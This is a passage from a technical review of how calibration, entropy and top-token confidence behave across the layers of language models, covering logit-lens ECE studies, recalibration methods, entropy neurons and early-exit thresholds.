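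With the full vocabulary, accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, because the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word. When accuracy is zero, the ECE equals the average confidence, so a flat distribution would have a low ECE and a distribution that peaks on "the" would have a high one, and both values would be unrelated to the article. Restricting the choice to A and B removes this problem, but the layer may give almost no probability to either letter. Neither version is a useful measure of confidence in the answer until the option letters become the top tokens.

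The choice matters much less at the last layer, where the two versions of the ECE differed by at most about 0.05. For Llama-3-8B on LUN, a set of 1,500 test articles, they were 0.016 and 0.021. The difference was largest for Mistral-7B on the same articles, where the second value (0.101) was about twice the first (0.048).

The researchers found that ECE rose and then fell in the late layers for all three models on all three datasets. The table gives accuracy and full-vocabulary ECE at the last layer.

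| Model | PolitiFact | LUN | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.744, ECE 0.120 | 0.869, ECE 0.016 | 0.596, ECE 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.767, ECE 0.182 | 0.887, ECE 0.070 | 0.623, ECE 0.289 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.744, ECE 0.075 | 0.773, ECE 0.048 | 0.585, ECE 0.176 |

These results suggest that ECE commonly falls in the later layers under the logit lens, but it often remains large. On GossipCop, where accuracy is lowest, all three models remain badly overconfident. The PolitiFact values are less certain because the test set has only 90 articles. If those fell into five bins, a perfectly calibrated model with Mistral's accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.08, so Mistral's 0.075 is consistent with perfect calibration.

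In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, another language model rewrote the articles, giving fake news the style of a reputable newspaper and real news the style of a tabloid. Accuracy at the last layer fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, while confidence stayed high and the ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The most damaging of the four sets of rewrites pushed accuracy below 50% in all nine cases. In a separate comparison, sensational or emotional rewrites raised the ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, whereas neutral or professional ones changed it by −0.03 to 0.10. The low ECE on LUN was therefore specific to the original articles. The researchers acknowledge that sensational rewrites might degrade the models on any task, but they didn't test this.

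### A different result in other languages

Zhou and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the last layer. They tested models from eight families on MMMLU, a human-translated version of MMLU, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. For most languages other than English, a late-intermediate layer had a lower ECE than the last one. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the improvement began around layer 24. Reading layer 29 instead of the last layer lowered the ECE by more than 0.13 in German and 0.16 in Hindi. The pattern also appeared in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer.

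The researchers suggest that English-centred training and alignment tune the last layer to English outputs, while the layers before it use a representation shared across languages. This fits the evidence that middle layers encode concepts before the output language dominates, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

Zhou and colleagues measured final-token calibration by tracing the probability of the model's final answer back through the layers and comparing each layer's value with whether the answer was right. They chose this measure because users see only the final answer and need to know how far to trust it. Their result means that layer 29's probability for the final answer can be a better guide to whether it is correct than the last layer's, but not that layer 29's probability for its own top token is well calibrated.

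The two studies' main findings therefore don't conflict. Joshi and colleagues used English questions, and in English both studies found the last layer better calibrated than those shortly before it. But the curves differ in shape. Joshi and colleagues found a peak in Llama-3-8B near layer 28, while Zhou and colleagues found steady improvement in a closely related model. The choice of target probably can't explain all of this difference. Once accuracy has levelled off, most top tokens are likely to match the final ones, so both measures should show the peak.

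Other differences could explain it. The formula Zhou and colleagues give multiplies the intermediate vector by the unembedding without the final normalisation, which would change the scale at every intermediate layer. Their prompts also had eight worked examples instead of none, and most of their models had received further training to follow instructions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which examines only the final output, argues that ordinary next-token training should often produce calibrated answers, but that we have no reason to expect this after reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods. A difference in raw ECE between a base model and an instruction-tuned one can therefore reflect their training more than depth.

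### Problems with the multilingual ECE

Some of Zhou and colleagues' ECE values can't be the weighted average that defines the measure. This is easiest to see with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score needs no bins, and the ECE can't exceed its square root:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |c_i - o_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2}$$

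Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $o_i$ is its outcome. For Mistral on Bengali questions, the Brier score was 0.117, so the ECE can be at most 0.34, but the reported value is 0.497. Accuracy was 0.1%. An average that weighted all ten bins equally would be close to 0.5, because accuracy is near zero in every bin and the bins' confidences average about 0.5. The ECE reported for Llama in Chinese, 0.419, is also too high to be consistent with the average confidences reported for right and wrong answers.

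If the layer-by-layer curves use the same calculation, a bin with three answers counts as much as one with 900, and a few very confident mistakes could determine which layer looks best calibrated. Zhou and colleagues found that the average ECE outside English changed little as they varied the number of bins from 10 to 25, but this doesn't rule out a problem with how the bins are weighted.

An accuracy of 0.1% means the model's top token was almost never the right letter, whereas guessing among the four letters would give 25%. Llama's average confidence in Chinese was 0.232, but the top option would have at least 0.25 if the four probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1. The scores therefore seem to be probabilities over the full vocabulary, and some of the apparent miscalibration may come from how the model formats its answer. The researchers repeated the comparison between English and other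 languages with two other scoring methods, and English was still better calibrated under both.

A low ECE can also occur when the confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one test, Llama solved maths problems in Bengali with written reasoning, and the average margin between the two most likely tokens served as the confidence. Only 18% of the answers were right. The ECE was 0.660 at the last layer and 0.016 at layer 23, but margins of about 0.18 on every problem would have produced nearly the same low value. The AUROC is needed to tell whether the margins at layer 23 were higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

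### Recalibrating each layer

A fixed bias in a layer's confidence is usually easy to repair. The simplest method divides the layer's logits by a single temperature, chosen on held-out examples to minimise the log loss on the right token $y_i$:

$$T_\ell = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_i -\ln \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_\ell^{(i)}/T\big)_{y_i}$$

This differs from a temperature that matches the model's final distribution, which would copy any overconfidence in the output.

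The fitted temperature also helps with entropy. At the minimum, the derivative of the log loss with respect to $1/T$ is zero, so the right token's average logit equals the average logit under the rescaled distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_y] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p(v)\,z_v\Big]$$

The log loss is $\ln Z - z_y/T$, where $Z$ is the softmax's denominator, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $y$ is the correct token. The entropy is $\ln Z - \sum_v p(v)z_v/T$. Fitting the temperature $T$ by minimizing the average log loss makes the average entropy equal to the average log loss on the fitting data. The entropy can still be too high on some questions and too low on others, and it isn't a probability of being right.

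A monotone mapping turns either score into such a probability. The usual method is isotonic regression, which for entropy fits a curve that never rises as entropy increases. The invented example below shows this with 400 predictions from one layer, grouped into four ranges.

| Entropy (nats) | Predictions | Observed accuracy | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5–1.0 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
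| 1.0–1.5 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| above 1.5 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two middle ranges are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both their combined accuracy of 0.64. The procedure for top-token probability is the same, with the order reversed. Each layer needs its own mapping, because a top-token probability of 0.8 may correspond to an accuracy of 0.6 at layer 28 and 0.78 at the last layer.

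A monotone mapping can't improve the ranking because it never moves a lower score above a higher one. It can give different scores the same value, though, and these ties count as half in the AUROC, so the AUROC can move slightly in either direction. In Zhou and colleagues' results, isotonic regression changed it from 0.641 to 0.635 at Llama's last layer on MMMLU, and from 0.713 to 0.715 at the best intermediate layer on Belebele, a reading comprehension test.

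This limit applies only to cases that share one mapping. If a system stops at different layers for different inputs, separate mappings can rank a score of 0.7 from one layer above a score of 0.8 from another, which can improve the overall ranking. The limit also doesn't apply to temperature scaling, because the temperature acts before the softmax.

Recalibration helps clarify the multilingual study's findings. The table compares the last layer with the intermediate layer that had the lowest average ECE on validation data. Scores are averaged over the MMMLU languages, with one isotonic mapping for all languages.

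| Model and layer | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, last | 0.641 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Llama, best intermediate | 0.714 | 0.228 | 0.208 |
| Aya, last | 0.683 | 0.305 | 0.220 |
| Aya, best intermediate | 0.667 | 0.271 | 0.225 |

For Llama, the intermediate layer ranks answers clearly better than the last layer. Its Brier score is almost the same before the mapping and better only afterward, which suggests that its advantage comes more from better ranking than from better calibration. For Aya, the intermediate layer has a better Brier score before the mapping despite ranking answers worse, so it is probably better calibrated. But fitting a mapping to the last layer removes that advantage. In this test, an intermediate layer is therefore worth using for Llama, while recalibrating the last layer is simpler for Aya.

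Zhou and colleagues got their lowest ECEs, 0.031 for Llama and 0.035 for Aya, by choosing a set of layers for each language, averaging their distributions and fitting an isotonic mapping for that language. They compared this with the last layer, using one mapping for all languages. The last layer with a separate mapping for each language would be a fairer baseline, since Llama is underconfident by 0.19 in Japanese and by almost nothing in Bengali, and no single mapping can fix both. The separate mappings also lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.729 to 0.691.

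Fitting and testing on the same data makes any of these methods look better than it is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over every layer of 12 models, using trained classifiers that label statements as true, false or neither. The researchers used the same data to fit the calibration mapping and to choose the layer with the lowest log loss. They used the result only to select a layer, and kept a separate test set to estimate calibration on new examples. With 32 layers to choose from, the lowest ECE will partly reflect luck even if no mapping is fitted.

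In Zhou and colleagues' maths test, choosing layers on one part of the data and testing on another lowered the average expected calibration error for languages other than English from 0.384 to 0.193, but raised it for English from 0.148 to 0.181. The test had only 100 problems per language, so some of the remaining error is sampling noise.

A mapping also depends on the kind of text used to fit it. Llama's ECE on the original LUN articles was already 0.016, so a mapping fitted to them would change very little. It would therefore leave almost all of the error on the rewritten articles, where the average ECE was about 0.34.

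### What is known about entropy

There is very little published evidence on how well calibrated entropy is at intermediate layers. Joshi and colleagues and Singh and colleagues computed their ECEs from probabilities. Zhou and colleagues plotted average entropy beside the ECE and noted that both fall in the late-intermediate layers, but they still computed the ECE from the final token's probability. An average over many questions also can't show whether the low-entropy answers are correct.

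A direct test would be to fit an isotonic mapping to each score at every layer, on the same training examples, and compare the results on new ones. The ECE would be a poor way to choose between the scores, because both mappings are designed to make it small. The Brier score and AUROC would be more informative, because they depend on how well each score separates right predictions from wrong ones. The test needs at least three options, or the full vocabulary. With only two options, whose probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, both scores rank predictions identically, so isotonic regression would give them the same confidences.

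## How the last layers change confidence without changing the predicted token

Fitting a temperature to a layer corrects its average error in confidence, but later layers may adjust confidence more on some prompts than on others. Some of that adjustment comes from individual neurons in the last layer, which flatten or sharpen the distribution over tokens while mostly keeping their order. An earlier layer's confidence may therefore differ from the model's final confidence, even when its top token is already the final one.

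### Entropy neurons

A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feedforward network. The last layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. At each position in the text, neuron $i$ has an activation $n_i$, a number that depends on the input, and adds $n_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector of output weights.

Researchers studying GPT-2 noticed a few last-layer neurons with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were presumably useful for something. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they affect the output.

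Multiplying $w_i$ by the unembedding shows how much each token's logit changes per unit of activation. Changing every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. To find entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that have large weights but change all the logits by nearly the same amount.

Entropy neurons have little direct effect on the logits because they write to the unembedding's near-null space, a set of directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding turns a 768-entry vector into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition splits the 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the unembedding stretches a vector along each one. Ordered from largest to smallest, these factors drop almost to zero around number 755, which leaves about a dozen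 directions with hardly any effect on the logits. The output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely in those directions, whereas a random vector would have about an eighth of its length there.

The final normalisation divides by the vector's full length, including directions that the unembedding ignores, so an entropy neuron can shrink all the logits by making the vector longer. Joshi and colleagues removed the weakest directions from Phi-2's unembedding, but this probably did not disable the mechanism, because the normalisation would still have divided by the full length.

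### The arithmetic

Suppose the final vector has length 4 in the directions that affect the logits and length 3 in the ignored ones. The two parts are perpendicular, so the total length is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$. If an entropy neuron raises the ignored part to 7, the total becomes $\sqrt{4^2+7^2}\approx 8.06$, and every logit shrinks to $5/8.06 \approx 0.62$ of its previous value.

The table shows the effect of this when only two tokens have any real probability and their logits start 3 apart. In the top row, the ignored part is removed completely.

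| Ignored part | Total length | Logit gap | Top-token probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.977 | 0.954 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 8.06 | 1.86 | 0.865 | 0.731 | 0.40 |

The top token is the same in every row. As the ignored part grows, the top token's probability and the margin fall and the entropy rises. The same holds for a full vocabulary. In this example the mechanism can flatten the distribution much more than it can sharpen it, because removing the ignored part widens the gap only from 3 to 3.75, while enlarging it can bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero.

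The example leaves out two effects that could reverse the order of two almost tied tokens. The unembedding's weakest directions still have a small effect on the logits, so a large push along them can change some tokens' logits slightly more than others. LayerNorm also adds a learned shift after the division, and the shift's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, has no such shift.

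Flattening the distribution from the second row to the third raises the log loss by 0.10 nats if the top token comes next and lowers it by 1.04 nats if the other token does. It therefore reduces the average loss when the top token is wrong more than about 8% of the time.

### Switching the neurons off

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by ablation. They fixed a neuron's activation at its average over a sample of text, which removes its dependence on the prompt, and measured the average absolute change in the log loss. Then they repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. The two changes should be about equal if the neuron acts directly on the logits, but the second should be close to zero if it acts only through the vector's length.

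In GPT-2 Small, on 25,600 tokens of web text, there was no significant difference between the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons. The difference was large for the six entropy neurons, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The researchers also found neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B, but their strength varied. Holding the divisor fixed removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. It removed only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma, where most of the effect came directly through the logits, so the example above describes those models less well. The reason for the difference isn't known, but dropout, a training technique that sets random entries to zero, may contribute. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout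 had a more pronounced near-null space.

Because these measurements use the absolute change in loss, they show how strongly a neuron acts but not whether it helps. To find out whether it helps, Stolfo and colleagues looked at individual tokens, capping the activation of neuron 2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, at its average. The loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose sharply where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2-7B had the same two effects.

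One would expect this pattern from a hedge against confident mistakes. The pattern also means the neuron lowers confidence on many correct predictions, so a drop in top-token probability at the last layer isn't evidence that a particular prediction is wrong.

### Repeated text

These neurons have a clear role when text repeats. A model can often predict the next token in a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed. Attention components called induction heads do this, and the model becomes very confident.

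Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 200-token inputs, each made of a 100-token passage repeated once. In the second half, loss and entropy fell sharply, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then limited each neuron's activation in the second half to its average from the first. Limiting neuron 2378 this way reduced entropy by up to 70%, making the model far more confident.

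The effect was weaker in ordinary text. In 1,000 web passages that happened to repeat a run of six tokens, the same intervention lowered entropy by at most 20%. A six-token repeat is much weaker evidence that the copying will continue than a hundred-token repeat, so there may be less confidence to restrain. Also, when entropy is already low, a large percentage fall corresponds to a smaller change in probability than it suggests. If only two tokens are possible, a 70% fall from 0.40 nats raises the top probability from about 0.87 to 0.97.

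The induction heads seem to cause the neuron's response. When the researchers forced the main head, in layer 5, to attend only to the first token, neuron 2378's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated passages, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron responds mostly to repetition in the text.

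Another entropy neuron, 2870, is most active during the first few repeated tokens. If a text has already mentioned "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." might still introduce someone else, so high confidence in "Smith" would be premature.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also describe neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. These frequencies form the unigram distribution, which is a reasonable prediction when the context is unknown. Pythia-410M's predictions tended to be closer to this distribution when their entropy was high.

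If $f(v)$ is the frequency of token $v$ and the neuron adds $a \ln f(v)$ to its logit, the new probabilities are

$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,f(v)^a$$

A positive $a$ raises the probability of common tokens relative to rare ones, and a negative $a$ does the reverse. This acts directly on the logits and doesn't need the normalisation. It can also change the top token. Suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6 and "the" has 0.4, and "the" is 1,000 times as common. With $a = 0.1$, the odds shift towards "the" by a factor of $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$, which gives "the" 0.57 and "Canberra" 0.43. The top token changes, but the top probability falls by only 0.03 and the entropy rises by only 0.01 nats. If "Canberra" had started at 0.9, it would have remained the top token, with a probability of 0.82.

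To identify these neurons, the researchers ablated each last-layer neuron twice, the second time holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. Holding them constant removed around 60% of the effect of the strongest neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1B, these neurons moved the output relative to the unigram distribution about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a far larger effect.

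The same neuron can make a model less confident on some text and more confident on other text. In Pythia-410M, neuron 417 lowers the logits of common tokens, yet its activity brings the output closer to the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. The neuron raised entropy on ordinary text, but on repeated passages limiting its activation raised entropy, so there it must have been making the model more confident. This is likely because penalising common tokens lowers the top token's probability when that token is common and raises it when it is rare.

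A frequency correction, unlike a change of scale, has no fixed effect on top-token probability or entropy. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) treats the same tendency towards the unigram distribution as a direction in the vector just before the unembedding.

### Evidence from later studies

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of normalisation most directly, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor in GPT-2's normalisations with a constant, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned the model between steps. After this, lengthening the final vector in ignored directions should no longer change the probabilities. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on it in the version without normalisation.

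That version was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its ECE was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. (The paper prints the original's ECE as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of the increase in confidence. Baroni and colleagues consider it too large to come from that alone, and the original had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning with the normalisation left in place had already weakened the neurons' effect. Loss on web text was only 0.025 nats higher without normalisation than in this fine-tuned control, so GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without the mechanism.

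*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) found entropy neurons in newer base models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. But in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that fit the near-null space best had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable way to find entropy neurons.

They also found cases in which ablation changed the answer. Each of their prompts states something false and then repeats the start of the sentence for the model to complete, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally continued with "English", but after the researchers ablated 12 entropy neurons it continued with "Japanese". Such switches were rare. Of the prompts that Phi-1.5 had originally answered from its own knowledge, it still answered 99.5% that way after the ablation and switched to the false statement on 0.4%,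 compared with 0.2% after ablation of random neurons. When the original answer matched neither the model's knowledge nor the false statement, Phi-1.5 switched to the false statement on 2.5% of prompts, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Llama-3-8B switched on 6.2% of such prompts when its entropy neurons were ablated.

The model always chose its top token in this test, so a changed answer means a changed top token. Pure rescaling can't change the top token, so some of the neurons' effect must have reached the logits unevenly. The results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B are less convincing, since nearly a tenth of the random sets of neurons changed the source of the answers at least as often as the neurons being tested.

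Balogh interprets four of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons differently, putting 2123 and 2910 in a group whose outputs point towards function words such as "the" and "in", and 584 and 2378 in a group that suppresses wrong candidates. The two accounts may be compatible, because even a tiny direct effect on the logits favours some tokens over others. Balogh ablates whole groups and measures the total change in perplexity, so the results can't show how much of the effect comes through the normalisation.

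In the same study, the last feedforward network as a whole did change predictions. At 77,950 positions where seven other neurons all indicated predictable text, the network moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, yet lowered the correct token's average probability by 0.020. A correction for overconfidence could produce this combination of higher accuracy and lower confidence in the correct token.

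The evidence for instruction-tuned models is limited. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) picked ten entropy neurons in each of several base and fine-tuned models from the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. Each base model shared eight to ten of these neurons with its fine-tuned version, and their weight statistics were nearly identical. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why instruction tuning changes a model's confidence.

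That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Du and colleagues compared only weights, but fine-tuning can change a neuron's inputs, making it more or less active even if its output weights stay the same. They also considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, which may have excluded the most relevant ones in Llama-3.1-8B if it resembles Llama-3-8B. No one appears to have published an ablation of entropy neurons in an instruction-tuned model, and these studies of entropy neurons covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

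### What an early reading leaves out

All the neurons described here are in the last layer, so stopping even one layer early skips them for every token. In Phi-2, entropy neurons act mainly through the normalisation. Their effect may contribute to the late fall in calibration error, but that fall begins before the last layer, so it must have other causes too.

Suppose the logit lens gives the top token a probability of 0.953 on two prompts just before the last feedforward network. On the first prompt, an entropy neuron then lengthens the vector as in the worked example, and the final probability is 0.865. On the second, nothing changes, and the probability stays at 0.953. A single temperature for the layer would give both prompts the same value, which would be too high for the first or too low for the second. The early reading would give the right top token on both prompts but would not show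 the difference in confidence.

A tuned lens could recover some of this. The induction heads that influence neuron 2378 are in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 Small's 12, so the vectors after those layers may already contain a sign that the text is repeating. The lens's matrix could use that sign to lengthen the vector in the ignored directions, much as the entropy neuron does. Whether trained lenses learn to do this is untested, and a lens can't make a correction that depends on information its layer doesn't yet have.

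One can measure the change in confidence that an early reading misses by keeping only the positions in a text sample where the early and final layers have the same top token, and comparing that token's probability at the two layers. Repeated passages, such as quotations, boilerplate and code, are worth comparing separately because entropy neurons are known to have large effects there. If the early logit gap is too large by about the same amount everywhere, one temperature will correct it. If the gap shrinks much more on repeated text, a threshold chosen on ordinary prose will accept predictions there that have lower confidence at the final layer.

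The last layers' change in confidence matters little if you only want the final token, but it matters more when the number has to serve as a probability. Even the corrected number concerns the next token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) accordingly describes the neurons that make this change as calibrating the output, which is separate from how a model represents confidence in an answer while generating it.

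## Deciding whether an intermediate prediction will survive to the last layer

If later layers change only the model's confidence, someone who needs just the next token can skip them. Early exit does this by stopping at an intermediate layer once a score crosses a threshold and outputting that layer's top token. A good score predicts whether that token will match the last layer's top token, even if both are wrong. Entropy did this better than top-token probability in one direct comparison, but two others found almost no difference. The way researchers train the readout may partly explain these mixed results.

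### The exit rule

Let $c_\ell$ be the confidence score at layer $\ell$ and $\lambda_\ell$ its threshold. The model exits at the first layer where $c_\ell \ge \lambda_\ell$, or runs every layer if none qualifies. If the score is entropy, the condition is $c_\ell \le \lambda_\ell$ because lower entropy means higher confidence.

Stopping early on a token leaves later tokens without some of the vectors they need. Attention at each layer uses the earlier tokens' vectors from the layer below, and a token that exited at layer 10 has no vectors above that layer. A common fix is to copy its layer-10 vector to the higher layers. These copies are approximations, so they can cause errors later in the text even if every token that exited early was the right one.

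Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, used this fix in CALM, an early-exit method they tested on Google's T5 models. They tried three scores:

- the margin between the two most likely tokens
- the cosine similarity between the vectors of successive layers, which is high when a layer has changed little
- a small linear classifier, trained to predict from the vector whether the layer's top token matches the last layer's

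"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" (CALM) estimates how much computation early stopping could save by letting an 8-layer model stop at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. This requires knowing the last layer's token in advance. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its news summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. But CALM's training teaches every layer to predict the next token, so an ordinary model may save less.

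The similarity score and the classifier save computation by skipping the unembedding, but they did poorly on a newer model. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) fitted a readout similar to the tuned lens at layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. An early token counted as acceptable if it was in the smallest set of tokens holding 90% of the full model's probability. Confidence from the readout predicted acceptability with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, while a linear classifier on the vector reached 0.59 to 0.75. The similarity of successive layers had almost no predictive value, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11.

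### The top token settles before the others

A layer's top token can already be final even when confidence at that layer is low. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. They used only positions where the top token had settled by 85% of the way through the network, and recorded the layer from which each of the five highest-ranked tokens kept its rank. The top token tended to settle first, then the second, and so on.

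Probability can keep shifting among the lower-ranked tokens after the top token has settled. At some positions where this happens, a threshold on entropy or top-token probability would keep the model running even though the top token would no longer change.

Lioubashevski and colleagues think the model settles the ranks of its predicted tokens one at a time. A classifier predicted from a layer's vector which rank would settle next with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. They used the classifier as an exit rule, stopping at the first layer it assigned to the second-ranked token. They report that this balanced speed and quality better than rules based on the margin or the similarity of successive layers, but they did not compare it with entropy.

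The same order appeared in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so it may have a simpler cause. Among thousands of scores, the gap between the highest and the second highest is usually larger than the gaps further down, so small updates would change the lower ranks more easily than the first.

### Entropy does best on Pythia

*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding* (Valade, 2024) compared top-token probability, entropy and the margin on six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model had four exit heads, spaced evenly through its layers. An exit head has the same form as the final output layer but its own weights. The heads were trained on 500,000 text samples to match the model's final distribution, while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

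In Valade's comparison, entropy had the highest AUROC on all six models for predicting whether an intermediate layer's top token would match the last layer's, and its AUROC tended to rise with model size. Valade plots the comparison as curves, and the text ranks the scores but doesn't include the AUROC values or the gaps between them.

Entropy may do better than the margin because a wide spread of probability is a sign that the layer has little information about the outcome, even if no single rival is close. This result is somewhat unexpected, since the margin measures how close the nearest rival is, and a token with a close rival is the easiest to overtake.

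The top-token probability of a head trained this way is not an estimate of the chance that its top token will match the last layer's, so other scores could predict agreement better. Suppose the head gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4 on two kinds of prompt. On the first kind, the last layer always gives the same probabilities, so A is always its top token. On the second, the last layer puts all its probability on one token, which is A for 60% of prompts and B for 40%. The head matches the average final distribution in both cases, but its top token agrees with the last layer's on 100% of the first kind of prompt and 60% of the second.

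The result covers only one family of fairly small base models, all with trained heads, and it concerns whether a head's prediction agrees with the last layer's, not whether it is correct. Valade also seems to have pooled the four heads into one curve per score and model. Deeper heads agree with the last layer more often, so a score could do better on the pooled curve by tracking depth well. That advantage would not help in practice, because each head has its own threshold.

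Valade also compared heads that began as copies of the model's final output layer with heads that began with random weights. The copied heads did better at first, but the random ones soon overtook them. The copied heads tended to have low entropy even when they were wrong, which makes any entropy threshold less useful.

The training loss may also have added some overconfidence. As printed in the paper, it measures the KL divergence from the head's distribution to the model's, the reverse of the tuned lens's objective. Suppose the last layer assigns three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) on half of the prompts and (0.5, 0.01, 0.49) on the rest, and the head can't distinguish the two groups. The tuned lens's objective would train the head to output the average, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The reversed objective would train it to output about (0.78, 0.11, 0.11), because it penalises any probability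 on a token to which the model sometimes assigns a very low probability.

### Two comparisons without a clear winner

Kaplan compared the same three scores on Qwen2.5-0.5B, setting the thresholds so that the same share of tokens exited under each. The share of acceptable tokens differed by only about two percentage points between the scores.

The training target may explain the difference from Valade's result. Kaplan trained the readout to predict the token that the full model chose, so the probability it gives a token estimates the chance that the full model will choose that token. In the example with A and B, an ideal readout trained this way would give A a probability of 1 on the first kind of prompt and 0.6 on the second. If these estimates are calibrated, top-token probability equals the expected rate of agreement, and no other score computed from the same distribution can have a higher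 AUROC.

Real readouts are not perfectly calibrated, and Kaplan's test of acceptability is looser than a test of agreement. The results may also differ less than they appear to, since a small but consistent lead in AUROC could amount to less than two points at a given exit rate. Training both kinds of readout on one model would show how much the target matters.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) make the other comparison in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They used top class probability in their main experiments and compared it with two other scores on tweets that the model had to label as hateful or not. Risk and efficiency did not differ significantly between the three scores.

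This test could not have favoured any of the three scores, because with only two classes the top probability determines the other two. With a few more classes the scores can differ, but not by much. With four classes and a top probability of 0.7, entropy lies between 0.61 and 0.94 nats, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it can reach 3.86. If entropy's advantage comes from the long tail of unlikely tokens, most of that advantage will disappear when the model chooses from a short list of answers.

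### Setting a threshold

To set a head's threshold, Valade runs held-out text through the model and records, at every token, the head's score and whether its top token matches the final layer's. The user chooses a target rate of agreement, and the threshold is the loosest value at which the accepted tokens, as a group, still meet that target.

Here is an invented example with ten tokens, sorted from most to least confident.

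| Entropy (nats) | Matches final token | Agreement among tokens accepted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | yes | 0.83 |
| 1.3 | yes | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | no | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | no | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | no | 0.60 |

For a target of 0.8, the threshold is 1.3 nats and seven of the ten tokens exit, while a target of 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.4 nats and only three tokens exit. The target applies to the accepted tokens as a group. At the looser threshold, the three lowest-entropy tokens all match the last layer's prediction, but only three of the other four do, so accepting a token just below the threshold is riskier than the target implies.

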